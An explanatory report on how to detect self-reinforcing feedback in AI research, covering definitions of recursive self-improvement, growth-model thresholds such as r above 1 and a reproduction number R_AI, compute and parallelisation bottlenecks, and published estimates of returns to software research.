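# Detecting Self-Reinforcing Feedback in AI Research

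## What self-reinforcing AI research means and what a test must show

Self-reinforcing AI research is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help more in developing the next ones. Economists and AI researchers study it because a strong enough loop could keep AI progress accelerating even without extra chips or staff. It is hard to tell whether this has begun, because companies have also been adding chips, staff and money to AI research, and each of these can speed up progress.

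### The loop

The loop starts when researchers at an AI company use an existing model to write training code, carry out experiments and find the bugs that crash training runs. With that help they find improvements sooner, such as a better algorithm or cleaner training data. Many of these raise *software efficiency*, the amount of capability a given amount of computing power yields. The company then uses its chips to train a more capable successor than it otherwise would have. The researchers use the successor for tasks the earlier model couldn't do, and they find the next improvements even sooner.

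In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop as a growing workforce. AI adds to the number of effective researchers, and the larger workforce builds AI that adds more. They concentrate on software because a company can deploy an improved model almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They note that such loops are not new, since better chips also run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the research it can take over.

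*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which only a fraction of the help that a better AI model could give its successor survives review, testing and training. That help arrives after a delay, by which time further progress has become harder. An agent that works alone for days contributes little if its results fail evaluation. A team in which people check everything can still pass on most of the gain if the checking is quick. Chan and colleagues list other frictions: researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more.

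By late 2026, AI does a good deal of the work in AI research and writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI and Google report that AI assists with nearly all their technical work. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

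### Good's argument and the meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

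"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the second manages a 5% improvement, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the series levels off a little over 20% above the first machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Much of the later dispute is about whether something close to that premise is true.

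The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and people now use it for different things. A July note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these uses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it for fully autonomous development, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people, and they add that "we are not there yet".

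So whether recursive self-improvement began years ago or has not yet begun depends on the definition. Clark himself has used more than one. According to Cunningham, he distinguished in a June 2026 newsletter between a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity.

Autonomy and acceleration can also come apart. A fully automated laboratory might slow down as ideas ran out, and a laboratory full of people might accelerate. METR's researchers therefore dropped the phrase as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is. Two terms are enough for that:

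- A *feedback loop* exists when better AI makes AI research more productive, which produces better AI.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* is feedback strong enough that progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. The formal definition in Cunningham and colleagues is stricter and allows those inputs no growth at all.

### Kinds of growth

Growth is *linear* when a quantity gains the same amount each year. It is *exponential* when the quantity gains the same percentage each year, so each doubling takes the same time. It is *super-exponential* when the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Hyperbolic* growth is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. Each column below starts at 1.

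| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Super-exponential without an end date (one doubling in year 1, two in year 2, and so on) | Hyperbolic (6 divided by the years left until year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 2,097,152 | infinite |

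The hyperbolic column is the lowest of the four until year 5, when it equals the linear one. Only its rising percentage growth shows that it is hyperbolic, going from 20% in the first year to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. Its value doubles in three years, then in another year and a half, then in another nine months.

One equation covers most of these cases. If *A* is capability, its rate of change is *k* × *A*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and the exponent *p* sets the kind of growth. Growth is linear when *p* is 0, exponential when *p* is 1, and hyperbolic when *p* is above 1. (The hyperbolic column has *p* = 2.) Many models of AI progress use this form, and in them all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this comes from the choice of formula. If capability instead grows at the rate *A* × log *A*,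 it eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A hyperbola might describe progress well until some limit that the equation leaves out takes over.

Whether growth is linear, exponential or super-exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so linear growth on the index is exponential growth in their measure of capability. Anyone who reports super-exponential growth therefore has to specify the scale.

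### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of AI feedback often conflate three claims: that progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the feedback now sustains itself. Evidence for one may not establish the others.

To show that progress has sped up, an analyst needs a measure of capability that stays comparable over several years and must find an increase in its slope. The analyst does not need to identify the cause. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024.

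To show that AI caused a speed-up, investigators need to compare research done with AI to research done without it. No one can observe a whole AI company working without AI, so they use substitutes, such as trials that give AI tools to only some workers, or researchers' own estimates. Many of these substitutes are meant to estimate *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Labour uplift differs from the speed-up in overall progress because research also needs computing power and experiments that take time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of overall AI progress.

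Showing that feedback sustains itself requires still more evidence. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving it, progress might run at twice its old pace for years. AI would have caused the speed-up, but research would no longer be accelerating. For acceleration to sustain itself, each better model has to raise research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Growth models express this threshold as a formula. The evidence must therefore cover both the productivity gains and the growing difficulty over several generations of models. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, because a company can move fast on money and chips alone, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may still be too slow to notice.

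This claim has the least evidence so far. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey experiments with systems that modify themselves. They find that some systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. None of the studies establishes that improvement reliably accelerates.

### Other causes of a speed-up

Four other causes can bend a capability trend upwards, and a test for feedback has to deal with each.

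The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Steady growth at that rate can explain steady progress, but computing power could explain a speed-up only if it grew faster or if one unusually large model temporarily lifted the trend. Software improved as computing power grew, and some software advances bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps a lot when a developer trains with a great deal of computing power and fairly little otherwise. Chan and colleagues warn that an analyst who credits all of that gain to research will overestimate what research could do with a fixed stock of chips.

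**Staff and money.** Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Money is harder to classify, because it can now buy AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Any resulting speed-up would come partly from running more AI and only partly from the AI being better. Sales create another loop, in which a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop separately, but on a chart of capability it could look just like a loop that runs through research.

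The April 2024 change in Epoch AI's index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI-driven research is a poor explanation for the change, because AI still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. A new training method like this may raise the trend permanently or only until developers use up its easy gains.

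**A change in measurement.** A company that tunes its models towards the tasks in an index will see its score rise faster than the models' general ability. Measured progress also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst handles the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

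### Null hypotheses, false alarms and power

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, the default explanation that an analyst keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. For AI progress, the null might be that capability has grown at a constant rate. Scores scatter around any trend, so the analyst calculates how often scatter alone would produce a bend at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen less often than some limit, commonly one time in twenty, the analyst rejects the null.

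The *size* of a test is how often it reports an effect when there is none, an error called a *false alarm* or false positive. Its *power* is how often it detects a real effect. Suppose an analyst uses a test with a size of 5% and a power of 60% to examine 100 technologies, 10 of which have self-sustaining feedback. The test will detect about 6 of the 10. It will also flag 4 or 5 of the other 90, so more than four in ten alarms will be false.

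Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Monthly checks on a single growing series share data, so their combined chance over a year is lower than 46%, but still above 5%. The 5% rate also depends on assumptions about how the data scatter, and the real rate can be much higher when those assumptions fail. One remedy is to run the test on series where the answer is already known.

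For AI, the choice of null hypothesis is probably the bigger problem. If a new training method changed the growth rate in 2024, an analyst would be right to reject constant growth but wrong to conclude that AI feedback caused the change. A more useful null hypothesis would be that computing power, staffing and known changes of method explain the whole trend. Testing it requires data on all three, much of which only the companies have.

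A test for self-reinforcing feedback has the least statistical power just after feedback crosses the threshold, when a warning would be most useful. In Burtsev's model, the extra growth starts at almost nothing and increases smoothly, so for some time the data look like an ordinary speed-up. A negative result in that period gives little evidence about whether the loop has begun to sustain itself.

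## Growth models and the point at which feedback sustains itself

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is easiest to derive for a company whose AI does all the research and whose stock of chips is fixed, so that only software can improve.

### The simplest model

Let *S* be software efficiency and *E* the cumulative research effort behind it, both equal to 1 at the start. The model makes two assumptions:

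- *S* = *E*^*r*, where *r* is the returns to research. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles software efficiency twice.
- Effort accumulates at the rate *c* × *S*, where *c* is a constant. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

By the chain rule, *S* changes at the rate *r* × *E*^(*r* − 1) × *c* × *S*. Since *E* = *S*^(1/*r*), the factor *E*^(*r* − 1) equals *S*^(1 − 1/*r*). Dividing by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

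growth rate of *S* = *r* × *c* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Counting effort gives the same result. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, because ideas are getting harder to find. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort as the one before, so the doubled workforce takes 1.19 times as long.

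Six months is a reasonable first doubling time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
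| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 3rd doubling | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 6th doubling | 14.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 10th doubling | 28.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| First ten together (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 148 | 60 | 38 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 55 |

With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 55 months. But the early rows hardly differ, and the second doubling arrives only about three weeks sooner than with *r* = 1.

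A company that fully automated its research would probably start faster than this. Forethought expects such a company to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. If that made research ten times faster, every figure in the table would be divided by ten, and the 55 months would become 5.5. But with *r* = 0.8, each doubling would still take longer than the one before.

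The value of *r* also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. In the standard growth model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, *r* is λ/β, where λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The simple model sets λ to 1, but λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the model reaches infinity in about 90 months.

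### Computing power and tasks that resist automation

The simple model has only one input, AI labour. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and a million AI researchers with nothing to run them on might achieve little. Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = (*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is labour from people or AI, and *w* is the weight of computing power. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When ρ is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

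To see the effect on AI research, let all the quantities equal 1 today and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, the labour term vanishes and output approaches *w*^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that is 32 times today's output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives nearly the same figure, about 30, for the speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. The cap is extremely sensitive to both parameters:

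| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, labour weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The weight of one third is roughly the share of model-training costs that went to researchers' salaries in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. No one has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between the rows.

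Even with a cap of 32, progress that would take a decade at today's pace would take about four months. But once labour was plentiful enough to approach that cap, better AI would barely speed up research any further. Progress could then keep accelerating only if accumulated ideas made new ones so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow together and the cap no longer applies. Forethought makes the same point about training time, since more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs.

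This reply depends on whether companies can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. As an extreme illustration, they give a formula in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. Under this formula, if computing power stops growing, capability soon stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their stock of chips kept growing. With a fixed stock, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work at small scale.

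Tasks that AI cannot do limit the loop in much the same way. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that stalls when the process AI can't improve uses most of the computing power. A spurt can also end because the other process has little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's potential can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

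### Limits on working in parallel

Even with enough chips and no tasks that resist automation, adding researchers may not increase research output proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second team repeating the first team's research adds no new ideas, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. Some research steps also can't begin until others are finished. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

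Growth models usually allow for duplication through a value of λ below 1, but they assume that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. Trammell instead limits that speed according to the tools available for dividing and coordinating work, such as Anthropic's teams of AI agents. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the rule that *r* must exceed 1 still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If they can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary in Trammell's model but not sufficient.

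AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model share its biases, so a large team of them is less useful than you would expect from its size. Individual AI researchers could also become more capable, which would speed up research without increasing their number.

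Researchers have barely studied how many agents can usefully work on a problem at once. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related METR experiment with a single agent run, in which the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. That result could come from a shortage of easy ideas and is weak evidence about the useful number of agents.

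### Loops that run through chips and money

The models so far hold the supply of chips fixed, so acceleration is harder to achieve in them than it would be in practice. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. They show that growth becomes super-exponential if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

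The test uses a matrix, a table in which each entry gives the percentage by which one sector's progress speeds up when another sector's technology improves by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Each sector's growth would slow if it relied only on its own feedback, which has a strength of 0.8, but the combined feedback has a strength of 1.1, so growth in both sectors accelerates.

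In a simple simulation using trends from AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the forecast depends heavily on that condition. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds for the separate loops, based on judgement rather than estimated from data: about 50% that software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

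Cunningham and colleagues likewise add economic loops to the software loop, so that either kind can push the total over the threshold. For software alone, they multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, *r*
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. In the simple model, effort rises one for one with software efficiency, so the condition is *r* > 1.

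In a rough calibration of the test to real data, Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the effect of software efficiency on capability at 6.5. For feedback to sustain itself, research effort would then have to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

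They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

The comparison suggests that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over that period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But an average can hide a recent increase, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The calculation also combines one model's index score with a staff survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even a value of *r* moderately above 1 would considerably reduce the gain needed for the loop to sustain itself, and at *r* = 1.7, 9% per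 point would be about enough.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev arrives at a similar threshold with a quantity that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each case causes more than one new case. The formula is

R_AI = χ × *a* / σ

where *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that help that survives review, testing and training, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If R_AI is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, they fade.

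Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 30%, half of that help survives, and the next improvement is 20% harder to find. R_AI is then 15/20, or 0.75. If the company improves its testing so that 80% of the help survives, R_AI rises to 1.2 without any change to the model. So the threshold is not a fixed level of capability. In the simplest model, where all the help survives and arrives at once, R_AI equals *r*.

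In Burtsev's model, a loop can also amplify slowly just after it crosses the threshold. If research gets harder at a rate of 50% a year, an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, and R_AI is 1.1, a company's small lead over its expected path would grow by about 4% a year and take nearly 18 years to double.

The delay also limits how fast a strong loop can run. With an R_AI of 2 and a six-month delay, a lead can at most double every six months, no matter how many chips the company adds.

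In this model, adding chips, money or staff does not change R_AI, because it speeds up the gains from feedback and the growth in difficulty by the same proportion. A company with an R_AI of 0.5 could double its pace by doubling its effort, but the effects of feedback would still fade from cycle to cycle.

Burtsev simulates several cases on a scale where 1 is the limit of what current research methods can reach, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The settings of each simulation determine the peak values of R_AI.

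| Scenario | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and Burtsev picked the feedback strengths to produce clearly different cases, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more useful. Feedback brings AGI forward even when R_AI never comes close to 1. With weak self-amplification, R_AI rises barely above 1 and drops back well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the baseline time. Crossing the threshold produces no obvious break in the path.

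In all these simulations, R_AI eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder near the limit. A new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another round of amplification.

An observer who watches only one company could also miss the threshold, because companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. As with software and chips in the example above, each company's reproduction number can be below 1 while the industry's is above 1.

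### Economists' doubts

Many economists expect the effects to be much slower, partly because ideas have become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that software and AI algorithms show the same pattern when the analysis leaves out feedback from AI.

An explosion can happen even if research keeps getting harder, as it has in this history. It is possible at *r* = 1.2, for example, where each doubling takes 78% more effort than the last. In the past, better seeds or chips did little to increase the supply of researchers. AI that does research could increase it directly, and the historical record doesn't settle whether that increase would be enough to offset the rising difficulty.

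A second argument is about "weak links", the slow steps that hold back a whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of such steps. In the production function above, if an input accounts for 2% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution is one half, an infinite supply of that input raises output by only about 2%.

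Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the whole US economy using its record of past automation. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their figures imply that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

Those projections concern the whole economy, while the feedback loop needs only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms, writing code and proving theorems while most industries changed slowly. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence against a loop inside AI companies. The weak-links argument still applies within those companies, where choosing research directions or waiting for large training runs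 could become the slow step.

A growth model fitted to past automation will predict growth that is too slow if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. AI's share of Anthropic's research work has risen steeply in 2026, though the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

Economists who take rapid growth seriously also disagree about how much automating research would raise growth on its own. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. In METR's July note, two of Cunningham's co-authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

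## Estimates of the returns to AI research

In the simplest growth model, feedback sustains itself if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers cannot measure *r* directly. They instead estimate it from past human research and assume that AI labour would bring similar returns.

### How researchers estimate r

An estimate needs two series. One measures research input, such as the number of researchers or published authors. The other measures software output, usually by how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The analyst then fits an *idea production function*, an equation that links the two. The usual choice comes from Jones's 1995 growth model:

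growth rate of *S* = θ × *I*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, *I* is current research input and θ is a constant. As before, λ reflects the gain from adding researchers, β reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and *r* is λ/β.

If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady percentage rates, there is a simpler way to calculate *r*. The growth in *I*^λ must then exactly offset the growth in *S*^β, so *r* equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58. Cunningham and colleagues used this ratio to get their value of about 1.

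With at least four measurements of efficiency, an analyst can fit the equation itself by finding the values of λ, β and θ that make the observed series most probable. With fewer, the analyst can start from a wide range of plausible values and use the data to narrow it.

### Chess, computer vision and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied these methods to five kinds of software and to the productivity of the US economy. The data mostly predate AI systems that could do research, so the results describe the returns to human work.

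| Field | Period | Estimate of *r* | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
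| US productivity | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.27 |

The intervals for chess and US productivity are approximations from the standard errors, and the one for productivity assumes that research has some effect.

Chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish the playing strength of its versions and the number of tests they run each day on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing power, which gave them about 255 measurements of efficiency.

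The shortcut greatly overestimates *r* on this series. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, while the full fit gives 0.83. With an *r* of 0.83, 23% growth in testing could sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, Stockfish's efficiency grew faster than that because the project was young and improvements were still fairly easy to find. An analyst with only the two growth rates would have reported increasing returns, probably a false alarm. AI research is also young, and its inputs have grown even faster than Stockfish's testing.

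Even the full fit has little power when *r* is close to the threshold of 1. If the true *r* were 1.2 and the estimate had a standard error of 0.15, as with Stockfish's data, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect that *r* exceeds 1 only about 38% of the time.

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency and a count of published authors. They began with a range for *r* of 0.03 to 37.5, and after fitting the data, their estimates were close to the simple ratio. A threefold error like the one in chess would put all of them below 1 except the one for SAT solvers. The SAT solver estimate relies on a two-year doubling time that no one measured. That doubling time was inferred from the finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware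 efficiency.

Some of these measures also don't fit the growth model, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The computer vision series tracks the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning series tracks how much experience a program needs to learn a game. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, puts most weight on chess and concludes that the evidence for self-sustaining software progress is not strong.

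In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the central values as between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval is entirely above 1. Using the average of the central values, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared.

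That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any of one another's work. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision estimate and adjusts it for the ways that fully automated research at a company with a fixed stock of chips would differ from past research.

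| Step | Reason | *r* after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training yields more capable models as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools also improve a trained model | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.75 | Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer collect easy gains at each new hardware scale | 1.7 |
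| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Some steps are based on data. The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of the doubling time for efficiency in image recognition, nine months from Epoch AI and 16 months from an OpenAI estimate that held performance fixed. The factor of 2 in the first adjustment is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Forethought chose 2 even though it gives more weight to the experiments.

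The median is sensitive to each of these choices. Using 1.7 instead of 2 lowers it to 1.02. Removing either upward adjustment lowers it below 1, and removing any one of the downward adjustments raises it to at least 1.6.

Forethought then sets a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is a factor of three below and above the median. It spreads the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1. That probability follows from the median and width Forethought chose, so it reflects judgement more than measurement. Forethought describes the results as heavily influenced by guesswork.

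### Whether labour can replace computing power

Even a high *r* may not be enough if research also needs more chips. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. Their panel data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind.

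Whitfill and Wu measured how companies responded to relative prices by regressing the logarithm of computing power per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to computing prices, allowing for permanent differences between companies. The slope estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

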